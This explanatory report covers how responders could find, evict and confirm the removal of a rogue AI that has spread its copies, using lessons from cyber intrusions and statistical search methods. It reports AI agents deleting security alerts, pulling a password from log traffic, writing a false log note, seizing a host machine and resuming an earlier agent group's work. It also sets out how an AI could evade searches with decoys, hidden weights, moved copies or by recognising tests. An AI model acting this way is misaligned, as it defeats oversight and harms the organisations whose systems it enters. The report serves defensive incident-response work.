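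Keeping the collector separate does not help if the intruder can get into it. The alerts that GPT-5.3-Codex deleted were already in a central system, and the model found a key that let it delete them. If the system had allowed entries to be added but not changed or deleted, the key would have been much less useful. Logs can also leak secrets on their way to the collector. In another OpenAI exercise, the model intercepted log data being forwarded and recovered a password from it. Companies should encrypt this traffic and keep passwords out of their logs.

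The most important limitation is that an entry may be false when it is written. If the server had reported 50 megabytes from the start, the collector would have protected a false number. Similarly, a secure log would preserve the false note about posting nothing that Mythos Preview's command printed. It would also preserve the command, so a reader who checked what the command did would see the contradiction.

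A log can also omit an event. If the entries are numbered, removing one leaves a gap, and a regular signal from each machine shows when its recorder has stopped. Neither measure helps if the recorder keeps running but doesn't log a particular kind of action.

### Comparing separate records

Investigators need another record of the same event to catch log entries that were false from the beginning. If the server's log shows that it sent 50 megabytes and its network provider measured 950, at least one record is wrong, even if both logs pass every fingerprint check.

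This is how Hugging Face and OpenAI connected their two investigations in July. The method is much more reliable when the records are independent. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an intruder has falsified each of two records. If the chances are independent, there is a 1% chance that both are false, and the intruder would also have to make them agree. But if one stolen administrator account gives access to both, the chance is still close to 10%. Responders should therefore ask who can change each record before they count it as separate evidence.

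Records that nobody has tampered with can also disagree, because clocks may be a few minutes apart and a network may count data that a server had to send twice. Investigators can measure the usual difference using a week of records from before the intrusion, if they are sure when it began. If the two records normally differ by 3%, a difference of 4% means little, but a difference of 900 megabytes in an hour needs an explanation.

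Comparison is hardest for actions that never leave one machine, such as reading a file or editing a program, because no outside party has a record of them. If the machine is virtual, the host machine that runs it can keep some records, such as which parts of the disk changed, and software inside the virtual machine normally cannot edit them. An intruder that controls the host could edit them. OpenAI's agents took control of a host on 19 July and might have done so. For the period after such a takeover, responders should not rely on anything the host recorded unless a copy had already left it.

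## Removing an intruder and checking that it is gone

Responders who can't trust a machine's records can still wipe the machine and rebuild it. Much of the standard method for removing skilled human intruders works this way. It is meant to leave the intruder no way back, even if nobody knows everything the intruder did. Nobody has yet reported a case where responders had to use it on a rogue AI that had copied itself to other people's machines.

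### The order of an eviction

One of the most detailed public procedures for removing an intruder dates from the SolarWinds break-ins, which the US government attributed to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The intruders added malicious code to SolarWinds Orion, a widely used program for managing networks. From there, they got past multi-factor login checks and into victims' Microsoft cloud accounts. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published the removal steps for affected federal agencies as *Eviction Guidance for Networks Affected by the SolarWinds and Active Directory/M365 Compromise* (2021).

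Responders first work out how far the intruder could have gone. They list every system that accepts the same logins as the compromised one, and trace each password or key the intruder might have taken to the systems it opens. An agency that couldn't confirm all its account activity was harmless had to assume the intruder held the most powerful credentials on the affected server. CISA warns that once an intruder has administrator credentials, fixing individual machines and accounts probably won't be enough. The organisation may have to rebuild its whole login system.

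Responders also keep their plans off any system the intruder may be reading. Chinese government hackers, for example, often break into mail servers or administrators' accounts to look for signs that somebody has noticed them, according to the FBI's joint advisory *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* (2025).

Eviction starts with disconnecting the whole network from the internet, and CISA expected it to stay disconnected for three to five days. This cuts all the intruder's remote connections at once, including any that nobody has found. CISA allowed a narrower cut only if an agency could identify every compromised machine and account connected to the internet. That is hard because an intruder using stolen credentials usually looks like an ordinary user.

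Next, responders reset the key that a Windows network uses to sign login tickets, since anyone who holds it can forge a ticket for any user. They have to reset it twice, because the network still accepts the previous key after the first reset. They then remove the malware they know about, check or reinstall the software on network equipment, and wipe and rebuild the machines the intruder altered.

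Responders change most of the other passwords and keys only after the rebuild. CISA says the order matters but does not explain why these changes come after the rebuild. The reason is probably that an intruder who still controls a machine could steal any new password typed into it. Responders also secure the cloud administrators' accounts before they cancel existing sessions, because otherwise the intruder could use one of those accounts to open new sessions.

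A computer that is switched off during the removal doesn't receive the changes. CISA therefore asks agencies to keep machines powered on, and suggests keeping any laptop that connects later in a restricted part of the network until somebody has checked it. For a rogue AI, the equivalent would be a backup disk that nobody plugged in during the search.

Finally, responders check that they have completed every task on every machine, and disconnect any machine where they haven't. They report the remaining risk to senior leaders, who decide when to reconnect. Responders continue extra monitoring for days and weeks afterwards, because the SolarWinds intruders showed "extreme patience".

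Organisations often get this sequence wrong, according to Jermaine Roebuck, CISA's associate director for threat hunting, quoted by MeriTalk. CISA's *Eviction Strategies Tool Released* (2025) announced free software to help, published that July. A responder enters the techniques the intruder used, and the software returns a list of countermeasures. It draws them from a database of more than 100, which gives the purpose, required preparation and risks of each, according to CISA's *Eviction Strategies Tool*.

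The resulting plan can only be as good as the list of techniques. If a rogue AI had hidden one of its methods, the plan would include no countermeasure aimed at that method. If the AI had planted false traces, responders would waste time on countermeasures they did not need.

CISA also distinguishes eradication, which removes malware and other technical traces, from eviction, a coordinated effort to remove an intruder and stop it from returning. OpenAI's first clean-up in July 2026 was closer to eradication than eviction, because it removed the agents' accounts and messages but left the agents with the same impossible tasks.

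### Acting now or watching for longer

Responders who act as soon as they find an intruder limit the harm, but they may miss footholds and will probably reveal that they are looking. Waiting lets them learn more about the intrusion, but the intruder can keep operating in the meantime.

The FBI advisory tends to support waiting before removing intruders. It says that evicting them completely and permanently may require learning the full extent of their access and then removing all of it at once, because a partial response could alert them. A response on one network could also lead them to hide better on others. If a rogue AI had copies at several companies, the first company's cleanup might therefore alert the copies at the others.

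SANS draws nearly the opposite lesson from the July attack on Hugging Face. It concludes that responders have to act before the analysis is finished, and that rebuilding is sometimes better than investigating when the attacker is automated. The intrusion went from scouting to a full parallel attack in four days. Alerts went off, but their severity was set too low and it was a weekend, so nobody called the on-call staff. The company later replaced every credential and rebuilt about a third of its environment.

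Both can be right, because they concern intruders that move at different speeds. Suppose responders have a 50% chance of knowing every foothold on the day they find the intruder, and each day of watching halves the chance that they have missed one. Suppose also that a human intruder has a 10% chance each day of adding a foothold that responders never notice, and that an AI that copies itself quickly has a 40% chance. The eviction succeeds only if responders have found all the old footholds and the intruder has added no hidden ones since.

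| Days spent watching | Chance of knowing all the old footholds | Chance of success against the human | Chance of success against the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 75% | 68% | 45% |
| 2 | 88% | 71% | 32% |
| 3 | 94% | 68% | 20% |

With these invented numbers, responders should watch a human intruder for two days before acting, but act against the AI at once. They would still fail against the AI half the time, so they should expect to need a second attempt.

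Bandwidth gives a rough idea of how fast an AI could spread. The trillion-parameter model described earlier takes 8,000 seconds to send over a one-gigabit connection, so one machine could send ten complete copies in a day. If every machine that received a copy also passed it on at that speed, there would be 1,024 copies, including the original, in just over 22 hours. Most would be stored rather than running, because there wouldn't be enough accelerators, and stored copies are the hardest to find. No AI system is known to have spread like this.

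Responders can sometimes avoid the choice by immediately blocking large outgoing transfers, which would make it much harder to get the weights out, and continuing to watch everything else. The AI might take the block as a warning, or as an ordinary fault, as one of OpenAI's agents did in July.

On its own cluster, a developer can pause every process at the same moment, copy the memory and disks, and study the copies while nothing is running. This gives the developer a fairly complete record of the cluster's state without giving the AI more time to act.

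A developer can't cut off every machine at once when some belong to others. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, distinguishes between systems that one organisation governs alone, systems that several organisations share under agreed rules, and the open internet. Each organisation has less control at each step. The framework is about deploying agents, but the same limit applies to taking one down. Cutting off an AI at twenty companies simultaneously requires all twenty to agree, and the AI can keep copying itself until the last company is ready.

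### The integrity checker that missed intruders

Ivanti Connect Secure is a gateway that lets staff reach their company's network from outside. From December 2023, intruders exploited previously unknown flaws in it. Ivanti supplied an Integrity Checker Tool, which looks for files that differ from the ones that should be on the device. TechTarget reported that Ivanti released an external version in January 2024 after attackers had manipulated the built-in one.

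Neither version could reliably detect a break-in. CISA's *Threat Actors Exploit Multiple Vulnerabilities in Ivanti Connect Secure*, published with partner agencies on 29 February 2024, says investigators found the intruders' programs on gateways where the tools had reported no mismatched files. Intruders had also overwritten files and altered timestamps to make a gateway look clean.

CISA's researchers then tested a gateway in a laboratory and concluded that an intruder might keep the highest level of access even after a factory reset or software upgrade. Ivanti replied that the technique would not work in live environments and that it knew of no case in which an intruder had kept access this way. Ivanti also released an updated external checker.

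Ivanti may be right that the laboratory result does not carry over to customers' devices, because CISA used a virtual appliance in a closed network. Even if it is, investigators had found that the earlier checkers missed intruders on real gateways, and Ivanti's reply does not address this. CISA and its partners advised owners to assume that a sophisticated intruder could survive a reset and stay dormant for any length of time.

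The underlying problem was that the check ran on the device being checked. CISA says that if the software on a device can modify the tool that validates it, the owner cannot trust the device again without returning it to the manufacturer. Looking for a rogue AI with an inventory program that it could have edited would have the same weakness. Responders should start the machine from separate, trusted media, or move its disk to another computer and read it there. A check from outside can also fail if it relies on a response from the intruder's own program, as it did when the Cisco infections disappeared from scans in 2023.

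### The email gateways that customers had to replace

Barracuda's Email Security Gateway screens a company's incoming mail. Intruders the FBI suspected of working for China began exploiting a flaw in the product in October 2022, and Barracuda noticed in May 2023. It sent out a patch on 20 May and a clean-up script on 21 May. The intruders changed their methods the same day, according to TechTarget's *Chinese nation state actor behind Barracuda ESG attacks*.

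From as early as 30 May, the intruders installed a new back door on selected gateways. Mandiant, the security company Barracuda had hired, found it on about 2.6% of the compromised devices, Cybersecurity Dive reported. The campaign was most intense in early June, after the clean-up had begun, according to Mandiant's account in SecurityWeek. Mandiant concluded that the intruders had expected a clean-up and built tools in advance to stay in their most valuable targets, SC Media reported.

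So the clean-up prompted the intruders to entrench themselves, which is the danger the FBI's 2025 advisory warns of. Because they put new back doors in the gateways they cared about most, an owner could not reliably judge the risk to a particular gateway from the fact that most had none.

Barracuda eventually told customers to replace affected gateways regardless of which patch they had installed (ITPro, *Barracuda Networks says hacked devices “must be immediately replaced” despite patches*). In August 2023, the FBI's *Suspected PRC Cyber Actors Continue to Globally Exploit Barracuda ESG Zero-Day Vulnerability* called the patches "ineffective" and advised customers to remove all the gateways. Mandiant estimated that intruders had compromised only about 5% of them. If that is right and every customer followed the FBI's advice, they would discard about nineteen clean gateways for each compromised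 one, because nobody could reliably tell the two apart.

Replacing the gateway was not enough either. The FBI said the intruders had hidden their traces so well that scanning the gateway alone would often miss them. It told customers to search their network logs for connections to the intruders' servers. Customers also had to replace every password and certificate stored on the device, because the intruders could use those elsewhere.

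### Salt Typhoon and the missing proof

Salt Typhoon is a Chinese espionage group that broke into US telephone and internet companies. Axios' *Telcos struggle to boot Chinese hackers from networks* (December 2024) reported that as many as 80 companies had probably been affected, and that officials had no timeline for removing the group completely.

Several large companies later said they had removed the intruders or contained the incident. Experts quoted in CyberScoop's *A house full of open windows* said these statements described one point in time and left out the many ways the intruders could get back in. Years of mergers had left the companies with a mix of old and new equipment, so an intruder who lost one route could often find another. A serious search of even one company might mean examining tens of thousands of devices.

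Responders also didn't know exactly what to search for. Silas Cutler, a researcher at the security company Censys, told CyberScoop that he had too few specific traces of the group to say with confidence that it was gone. Without such traces, a search that finds nothing is little evidence that the intruder has left. An AI that rewrote its own tools for each victim could put responders in the same position.

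Outsiders have struggled to check the companies' claims. Senator Maria Cantwell asked AT&T and Verizon for documents proving that they had fixed their networks. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Experts Agree U.S. Communications Networks Remain Vulnerable Following Salt Typhoon Hack* says neither provided any. This is her side's account, and a company could have legal reasons to withhold such documents, but without them the public has little more than the companies' word.

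In February 2026, an FBI official said the threat from the group was "still very, very much ongoing", according to CyberScoop's *FBI* (2026). He was talking about the group's activity in general, which had affected more than 80 countries, so his remark does not show that any particular company failed to remove the group. A company could have removed it completely without being able to prove that it was gone.

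### Networks that returned after a takedown

A botnet is a network of infected computers that somebody controls remotely. Police and technology companies have taken down many botnets and similar malware networks, but some have come back within months. The three cases below show different reasons why.

| Network | Takedown | What it removed | Return | How it came back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotet | January 2021 | Its control servers; an update in April then deleted the program from infected machines | November 2021 | Another botnet, TrickBot, installed a new version on machines it controlled |
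| Lumma | May 2025 | About 2,300 web domains, including the core of its control network | June and July 2025 | Its developers were still free and moved to other hosting companies |
| Danabot | May 2025 | Its known control servers | November 2025 | The leading suspects were in Russia, not in custody, and a new version appeared with new servers |

The takedowns removed most or nearly all of the infrastructure that investigators knew about. The exact share of the total is unknown because police can't count the servers they miss. The security company Trend Micro found that Lumma's attacks were back near their earlier level within about two months, so even removing a large share would have reduced attacks only briefly.

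In each case, the program's code survived, and so did somebody with a reason to use it. A single file of a rogue AI's weights could supply much of both the code and the motive, if the AI still pursued its goal once a person or program ran it. Removing 99% of the AI's copies could therefore achieve less than removing 99% of a botnet's servers, because a surviving copy could start again without its developers.

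Emotet's return shows why checking for only one intruder can fail. In the summer of 2021, a machine could have been free of Emotet but still have had TrickBot on it, which could install Emotet again. Responders who search only for a rogue AI's weights could likewise miss an ordinary program that would download the weights later, or another model's agents that would continue the rogue AI's work.

### Adapting the eviction to an AI

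The steps for dealing with a human intruder mostly apply to a rogue AI too, but responders have more to search for. On a developer's cluster, they would begin by comparing every stored set of weights with an inventory. An ordinary program can quickly find exact copies of a known model by their digital fingerprints.

Derived models are harder to find, because changing a single number in a file completely changes its fingerprint. Developers routinely fine-tune a model (train it further for a particular purpose) or compress it by storing each number less precisely. Both changes usually leave the weights measurably similar to the original's, so responders can compare the weights directly. The weights of a smaller model trained from scratch to imitate the original would not match, and responders could discover the connection only from training records.

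The list of copies to find grows quickly. A developer with 20 training snapshots of a model and three fine-tuned versions of each has 80 models. If it stores each one in two formats and keeps one backup of everything, there are 320 copies, and a search that finds 99% of them misses about three. OpenAI overlooked one quiet checkpoint for six days during its second clean-up.

Responders must also decide what to do with the models they find. If the unwanted behaviour came from training, models derived from the same snapshot may share it even if they have never misbehaved. The developer can delete these models, or store them securely if it needs them as evidence. It should keep transcripts of the rogue AI's work out of future training data so that later models do not learn the same methods.

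Outside the cluster, the closest equivalent to disconnecting the network is closing all the AI's accounts at the same time. Cloud accounts give it machines, payment accounts let it rent more, and code-hosting accounts can supply programs that its machines download automatically. Closing only the payment account leaves copies running on hacked machines, and an AI that loses only its cloud account can use its money to open another. Responders should also cancel the access keys and sessions that each account has issued, since some may keep working after a password change.

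Closing an account doesn't always remove what its holder set up. US regulators barred three Chinese state-owned carriers from offering services, but *Stranger Pings*, a report by the House Select Committee on China, found that the carriers' equipment and network links remained in US infrastructure. According to The Next Web's *Chinese carriers were pushed out of US networks*, the report says they may have helped keep Salt Typhoon's infrastructure running. A cloud company might similarly close a rogue AI's account but keep its disks or backups for a time, in case a customer wants them back. Responders should ask whether the account is closed and what happened to the stored data.

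Responders then search for anything a later agent could reuse, such as notes, stolen keys, scheduled jobs and half-finished tools. These may be in places people don't usually think of as storage, including package repositories, code comments and the notes that a harness keeps between runs. In July 2026, agents used a signing key left behind by an earlier group, which ran on a different model, to resume that group's work. Responders should copy this material to a disconnected machine before deleting it, because it may identify other victims.

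Responders also have to rebuild the harness and the systems that start agents automatically, because an altered configuration file could launch the AI again. As with the Ivanti gateways, they should use a machine that the AI has never controlled to compare software with trusted originals.

Responders can watch for an intruder's return by leaving decoy credentials that no legitimate user has reason to use. SANS expects these to work well against automated attackers, which tend to try everything they find, and says the team in the July attack regretted not having any. This is advice, not a test result, and an AI that suspected a trap could leave the credentials alone.

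Before responders reopen the system, people who took no part in the clean-up should test the result. CISA's companion paper for executives, *SolarWinds and AD M365 Compromise Risk Decisions for Leaders*, recommends that organisations without the necessary expertise bring in outside companies that have evicted sophisticated intruders before. If the intruder was an AI, such a team could repeat the inventory with its own software, try the routes the AI used and investigate unexplained files.

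It could also run agents on the suspect model in a replica of the rebuilt system that has no connection to real systems, and give them the same kind of tasks. That would have been a harder test than the brief connection check that OpenAI's first clean-up passed. However, the model might behave differently if it recognised the test.

### A checklist for AI eradication

The items below are in the order responders would normally complete them. For each one, we assume that somebody has checked the work using records the AI could not alter.

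| Item | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Responders have traced every credential the AI could have taken | Which systems it could have reached with those credentials | Systems it reached through an unknown flaw |
| They have planned the eviction on separate devices and accounts | The AI could not read the plan on the systems it had compromised | It may have inferred the plan from what responders did |
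| They have cut all known access at the same time | The AI can no longer use those routes | Unknown routes, and copies elsewhere |
| They have rebuilt the machines from trusted sources | Software the AI left on those disks is gone | Altered hardware or built-in software, and machines missing from the list |
| They have replaced all passwords, access keys and signing keys | The old credentials no longer work | New ones the AI obtained after the change |
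| Stored weights match the inventory, including derived models | There are no unexplained weights in the places searched | Encrypted or disconnected copies, and models missing from the records |
| Companies have closed its cloud, payment and code-hosting accounts | It can't use those accounts for machines, money or programs | Accounts in other names, hacked machines, and data the companies still hold |
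| Responders have removed notes, tools and scheduled jobs | Later agents can't reuse the ones found | Material in places nobody searched, and habits a model learned in training |
| An outside team has failed to find a copy or a way back in | The system withstood that team's methods on that date | Methods the team did not try |
| Monitoring has found no activity for a set period | No copy did anything the monitors could detect | Dormant copies, and activity outside the monitors' view |

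## Estimating what remains and deciding when to stop searching

Responders can complete every item on the checklist and still not know how likely it is that a copy survives. They need at least a rough estimate to decide when to stop searching. Gruetzemacher wants responders to keep each measure in place until they have verified that the threat is gone, but his framework doesn't cover how to verify this. Although their targets don't try to deceive them, people who search for shipwrecks, weeds and cattle diseases have worked on a similar problem for decades.

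### What responders learn from an empty search

Let p be the probability that a copy survives before the search starts, and d the detection probability, which is the chance that one search finds a surviving copy if there is one. If the searches are independent, a surviving copy escapes n of them with probability (1 − d)ⁿ. If there is no copy, every search comes up empty. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a copy survives after n empty searches is:

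p(1 − d)ⁿ ÷ [p(1 − d)ⁿ + 1 − p]

Suppose the probability that a copy survives is 0.5 before any search (p), and each independent search has a 0.3 probability of finding a surviving copy (d). The probability that ten searches all miss it is 0.7¹⁰, or about 0.028. After ten empty searches, the probability that a copy survives is therefore (0.5 × 0.028) ÷ (0.5 × 0.028 + 0.5), or about 2.7%.

Searching has the same kind of limit as waiting for a silent AI to act. Suppose half of the 50% comes from copies this method cannot detect, such as weights on an unplugged disk. Ten empty searches reduce the detectable half from 0.25 to about 0.007, but the other half stays at 0.25. The probability that a copy survives is then 0.257 ÷ 0.757, or about 34%. More searches cannot bring it below 0.25 ÷ 0.75, or one third.

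| Share of the survival probability the method cannot see | After ten empty searches | Lowest possible |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7% | 0% |
| 10% | 11% | 9% |
| 50% | 34% | 33% |
| 90% | 47% | 47% |

This floor is the main effect of hiding. If a copy is only hard to find, responders can compensate by searching more times. For example, if hiding reduced d from 0.3 to 0.1, they would need 34 empty searches instead of ten to reach 2.7%. But repeating the search doesn't help if the copy is somewhere the method cannot detect it, so responders need a different method. One that could reliably find half of the previously undetectable copies would lower the floor from 33% to 20%.

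The search for Air France flight 447 shows how a method can fail without anyone noticing. The plane crashed into the Atlantic in June 2009, and searchers spent 31 days listening for the acoustic beacons on its two flight recorders but heard nothing. Stone, Keller and colleagues estimated in *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447* (2014) that this search had a 77% chance of detecting a wreck in the area it covered. Their estimate allowed for damage to the beacons, including the likelihood that a crash that broke one would break both. The wreck was in that area. Investigators later connected a recovered beacon to a charged battery, and it made no signal.

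Stone and colleagues had doubted the beacons enough to draw a second map, which assumed that both had failed. The wreck was in a high-probability part of that map, and searchers found it in April 2011 after a week of looking. *Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447"* (2014) points out that they would not have found it if they had treated the area as already cleared.

Aircraft searched the surface for almost six days after the crash before anyone found debris. Stone and colleagues thought a working search was unlikely to fail for that long, so they assumed a 70% chance that the search had been ineffective for unknown reasons. Responders looking for a rogue AI can make the same allowance. If they start with a 50% chance that a copy survives and trust a search with a detection probability of 0.9, their estimate falls to 9% when the search finds nothing. With a 70%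 chance that the search did not work at all, it would miss a surviving copy with probability 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.73, and their estimate should fall only to 42%.

### Measuring the detection probability

All these results depend on d, which people tend to overestimate. Stone and colleagues never set the detection probability of a single sensor above 0.9, because past searches had shown that manufacturers' and operators' estimates were usually too high.

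Responders can measure d by planting harmless test targets. A separate team hides files that have the size and structure of model weights but cannot run, or programs that load an accelerator the way a model would. The team records the locations and tells the searchers nothing. The share of targets the searchers find is an estimate of d. In the Air France search, the sonar picked up oil drums and other small objects on the seabed, which accidentally provided a similar test and showed that the sonar was working, but there was no such check on the beacons.

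Suppose the team plants 20 targets and the searchers find six. The estimate of d is 0.3, but with so few targets, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.12 to 0.54. Ten searches that find nothing would leave a 22% chance that a copy survives if d is 0.12, but only a 0.04% chance if d is 0.54. A test this small can reveal that a search hardly works, but it can't support a precise figure.

The estimate also applies only to copies hidden in the ways the team thought of. Targets on machines in the inventory don't test whether the team can find copies on machines missing from it. The team should therefore include difficult cases, such as a quiet checkpoint like the one OpenAI overlooked. It is better to run the test before an incident, because a rogue AI that could watch the test would learn which hiding places work.

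### Sampling machines

A large network may have too many machines for responders to check all of them. If they check n machines at random and find every one clean, they can be 95% confident that no more than 3 ÷ n of the network is infected. *Missing data as data* attributes this "rule of three" to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. With 300 clean machines, the limit is 1%, because if 1% of the machines were infected, the chance of picking 300 clean ones would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or just under 5%.

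Even a 1% infection rate means 100 infected machines on a 10,000-machine network. To have a 95% chance of checking one particular infected machine, responders would have to check 9,500 machines. A sample can show that copies are rare, which is reassuring with an ordinary virus but much less so if a rogue AI can start again from one copy.

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, which applies the same rule to the side effects of drugs, advises asking how thorough the detection method was. If each check recognises only 60% of infected machines, 300 clean results put the upper limit on the share still infected at about 1.7%. If the check cannot recognise the AI at all, clean results do not limit how many machines could still be infected.

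Responders also have to choose the machines at random. If they check the ones that are easiest to reach, an AI can keep its copies off those. It cannot do this with a random sample unless it learns in advance which machines were selected. Responders also need a complete inventory to draw the sample from.

### Estimating how many copies there are

If responders have already found several copies, they can try to estimate the total from how often they find the same ones again. Ecologists call this capture-recapture. They catch some animals, mark and release them, and later check how many animals in a second catch have marks. Responders could do this without releasing any copies if two teams separately searched the same frozen snapshot of a cluster and compared what they found.

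If the second team finds 70% of the copies the first team found, it has presumably found about 70% of all the copies. The estimated total is therefore the first team's count times the second team's count, divided by the number of copies both teams found.

Suppose there are 100 hidden copies and two teams search independently, each with a 0.1 chance of finding any given copy. Each team finds about 10, with about one in common, so the estimate is 10 × 10 ÷ 1 = 100. This is correct but very unreliable, because there is a 37% chance that the teams have no copy in common, and then the formula divides by zero and gives no answer.

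If the AI adds 20 decoys that every sweep finds, each team will find about 30 copies, and about 21 of them will be the same. The teams will estimate the total at 30 × 30 ÷ 21, or about 43, when there are really 120. They will have found 39 different copies between them, so they will think only four are left, when there are 81.

The decoys cause this error because the method assumes that all copies are equally easy to find. A third sweep could expose the problem. On average, the teams would find 20 copies three times, about three copies twice and about 24 only once. If all copies were equally easy to find, they would not split into two groups like this. Responders could then set aside the easy group and estimate the size of the hard-to-find group separately. However, an AI could make some decoys harder to find than others, which would make the two groups harder to tell apart.

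An AI could also make the estimate too high. If the teams searched a live system instead of a snapshot, the AI could move each copy after the first team found it, so the teams would have fewer copies in common. Responders could then keep searching for copies that never existed.

### How other fields certify absence

Smallpox is the best-known case of certified eradication. The last natural infection was in Somalia in October 1977. Health workers kept searching for two more years, and an international commission certified the eradication in December 1979. The searchers were likely to detect any remaining cases, because nearly everyone who caught smallpox developed an obvious rash. The virus also had no animal host and did not persist in people who recovered, so there were few places where it could survive unnoticed.

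The exception was virus kept in laboratories. In 1978, a woman in Birmingham, England, died of smallpox that came from a university laboratory. In 2014, staff at a US government site in Maryland found vials of the virus from the 1950s in a storage room, and some of it could still grow. The commission had been right that smallpox was no longer spreading, but decades of successful surveillance had not found those vials because the virus in them was not infecting anyone. A stored copy of a rogue AI's weights would be similarly hard to find while it was not running.

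Vets certify that a country is free of a disease by combining evidence of varying quality. *Demonstrating freedom from disease using multiple complex data sources* (Martin, Cameron and Greiner, 2007) introduced a method for this that uses scenario trees. Each tree sets out the steps by which one part of a surveillance system could detect an infection and gives each step a probability. *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* calls this approach the current reference method.

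Responders could do the same for a copy on a rented server. Suppose there is a 0.9 chance that the cloud company's records include the server, a 0.5 chance that the company checks it, and a 0.6 chance that the check recognises the model. The chance of detection is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.27. If a separate search of payment records has a 0.4 chance of success, the chance that at least one search finds the copy is 1 − 0.73 × 0.6, or about 56%. Writing out the steps also shows responders where to improve. Here, getting the company to check every server would help most.

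Disease "freedom" usually means that an infection is rarer than an agreed threshold. In *Using scenario tree modelling for targeted herd sampling*, the threshold for two cattle diseases is 0.2% of herds. By the rule of three, showing that a disease is below that threshold takes 1,500 clean herds. A threshold makes sense for a disease that spreads, because an outbreak will soon pass it. A dormant copy of an AI may not spread, and a 0.2% threshold would still allow nearly 20 infected machines in a network of 10,000.

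Certificates for separate areas also give less confidence in the whole than in each part. If ten companies are each 95% sure that their own systems are clean, and their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

Biologists often have only a list of sightings to judge whether a species is extinct. In 1993, the statistician Andrew Solow proposed a way to do this mathematically. *Missing and presumed lost*, by Smith and Solow, applies the approach to the Caribbean monk seal, which people saw in 1915, 1922, 1932, 1948 and 1952. The calculation starts in 1915 and leaves out that first sighting. If the seals had survived until 2011, 96 years later, and people had kept seeing them at a constant rate, each of the other four sightings would have had a 37 in 96 chance of falling in the 37 years up to 1952. The chance of all four doing so is (37 ÷ 96)⁴, or about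 2%, which is strong evidence of extinction.

If the seals had been getting rarer before 1952, a long gap in sightings would be less surprising. Smith and Solow find that the figure then rises to 17%, too high to draw a conclusion. Responders could apply the same calculation to the dates of alerts, but if the AI went quiet after its first copies were caught, the version that assumes a constant rate would make them too confident that it was gone.

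Even a thorough search can miss a survivor. *Inferring Extinction Year using a Bayesian Approach* describes a Seychelles snail that nobody saw between 1997 and 2014, even though surveyors searched for it exhaustively in 2005 and 2006.

### Accounting for accelerators, power and cloud use

The accounting that helps responders judge a captured copy also works for a whole cluster. A cluster of 10,000 accelerators provides 240,000 accelerator-hours a day. If the records of approved jobs account for 238,000 of the hours that the hardware reports as busy or idle, the missing 2,000 equal 83 accelerators working all day, enough to run six copies of the trillion-parameter model described earlier.

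Records never match perfectly. If the usual discrepancy is 1%, 100 accelerators, enough for seven copies, could go unnoticed. A power meter with a 1% error could not detect a single copy either, because the copy's thirteen accelerators draw about 9 kilowatts, while the whole cluster draws about 7,000. The accounting becomes much more useful if the developer first stops every approved job, because any accelerator still working after that needs an explanation.

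Much of the relevant research is about verifying AI treaties. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would require monitoring of power, heat and network traffic at declared sites, but says such measurements from outside a data centre provide only "some clues" about its operations. Where monitoring is not good enough, operators would have to switch the chips off, and inspectors would check that they stay off. It is much easier to verify that a chip is off than to verify how somebody is using it.

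Undeclared machines are harder to account for. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests looking for hidden clusters with inspections, suppliers' records, and satellite or infrared images. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers tracking the chips more promising, because few companies make them and covert data centres may be hard to detect. Both papers mainly address large-scale AI projects. Thirteen accelerators use about as much power as an electric shower, so satellite images would not reveal them.

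Smaller models need even less. According to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), the 27-billion-parameter model Qwen3.6-27B runs on a single accelerator, which costs $1 to $2 an hour to rent and is 0.01% of the 10,000-accelerator cluster. An AI might also get hardware that cloud companies' records wouldn't link to it. In a 2024 post partly copied on Longterm Wiki, METR suggests that rogue agents could buy accelerators from shops or rent them through shell companies. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) warns that tracking down copies spread over consumer hardware or a botnet could be very difficult or "effectively impossible".

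If the accounts balance, responders can rule out running copies on the machines the accounts cover, except any small enough to fall within the measurement error. They cannot rule out stored copies or a copy that works inside an approved job.

### When another search is not worth its cost

Weed seeds can lie dormant in soil for years, much as an AI's weights can sit in storage. Because of this, and because surveys miss plants, *Optimal eradication* (Regan, McCarthy and colleagues, 2006) calls certainty of eradication "fanciful". It also rejects arbitrary thresholds, such as a 5% chance that the weed survives, and proposes stopping when the expected cost of more searching exceeds the expected benefit.

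In a simple version for a rogue AI, responders should search for another day as long as:

v × d × H > C

Here v is the current probability that a copy the method can detect survives, d is the detection probability, H is the harm responders would prevent by finding the copy, and C is the cost of the day's search. Suppose C is $480,000, the daily cost of keeping the 10,000-accelerator cluster idle, and responders initially estimate a 50% chance that a copy survives.

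| Harm prevented | Detection probability per day | Survival probability the method cannot see | Days of searching | Chance that a copy survives at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 0.3 | None | 12 | 1.4% |
| $1 billion | 0.3 | None | 19 | 0.1% |
| $100 billion | 0.3 | None | 31 | 0.002% |
| $100 million | 0.1 | None | 29 | 4.5% |
| $100 million | 0.3 | Half | 9 | 34% |

Responders don't need a precise estimate of the harm to use this rule. Making the harm a thousand times greater lengthens the search from 12 days to 31. The search length is more sensitive to the detection probability, since reducing that from 0.3 to 0.1 adds 17 days.

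In the last row, responders stop earliest even though the danger is greatest, because after nine days more of the same search would find too little to justify its cost. They should stop using that method, and either put the money into another one or keep some containment in place. Treating the end of the search as an all-clear would be a serious mistake.

If responders don't know d, they can use the pattern of sightings instead. *Using sighting records to declare eradication of an invasive species* combines Solow's approach with a stopping rule similar to Regan's. It finds that responders generally need more empty surveys before stopping if they assume that sightings were already becoming rarer.

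### When the target adapts

A rogue AI that noticed each search could hide better before the next one, which weeds and wrecks can't do. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a copy survives before the searches begin, and that the probability of detecting it starts at 0.3 and falls by a third after every search. After ten searches that found nothing, the chance that a copy survives would still be 27%. Responders who assumed the detection probability had stayed at 0.3 would calculate 2.7%.

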